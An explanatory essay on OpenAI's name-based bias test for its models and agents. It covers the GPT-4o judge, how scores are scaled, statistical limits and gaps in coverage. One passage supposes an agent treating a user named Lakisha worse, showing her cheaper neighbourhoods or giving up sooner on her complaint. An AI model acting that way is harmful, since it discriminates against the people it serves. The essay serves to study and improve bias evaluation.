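OpenAI has turned its name study into a routine test for new models. The user says something like "Hi, I'm Ashley" and, after the model replies, makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o judges whether the answers to users with male and female names differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that an agent that can browse the web and use other software did slightly better on this test than earlier models, both with and without its tools.

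In July 2026 OpenAI used the test on GPT-5.6, with GPT-4o still as the judge. The test had more than 600 prompts, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had often given biased answers to them. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as hard as those in ordinary use, so it divides the score by ten to estimate how often users would encounter the bias.

That estimate is rough because a new model may have different weaknesses from GPT-4o-mini, so the prompts may not be ten times as hard for it. Small improvements can also be due to chance. If one model gave biased answers to 5% of 600 prompts and its successor to 3%, OpenAI would report a fall from 0.5% to 0.3%. That difference would not be statistically significant under a standard test that treats the two sets of results as independent, although comparing the models prompt by prompt might show whether the improvement was real.

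The routine test also covers less than the 2024 study. It compares only male and female names and drops race and ethnicity, on which GPT-4o agreed less with human raters.

A fairy tale is also a poor test of an agent, because an agent can do more than write. It might show a user called Lakisha cheaper neighbourhoods when she asks it to find a flat, or give up sooner on her complaint. To detect this, an evaluator would have to give the agent the same job under different names and compare the searches it ran, the options it rejected and the final result. OpenAI manually tested how its agent handled a related risk, requests to make important decisions, such as those about housing, jobs or credit, based on highly sensitive personal data. The agent responded correctly in all ten tests, but those requests openly involved such data, and a name can influence an agent without anyone mentioning race.

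OpenAI switched off memory when it launched that agent, to stop attackers from stealing what ChatGPT had stored about a user. A chatbot with memory may store a user's name, religion and job, as well as details about their health and children. An evaluator could test it with invented histories that differ in one detail, such as whether the user attends a church or a mosque. But real histories differ in many ways at once, and using them would require an evaluator to handle far more private information than a demographic label.
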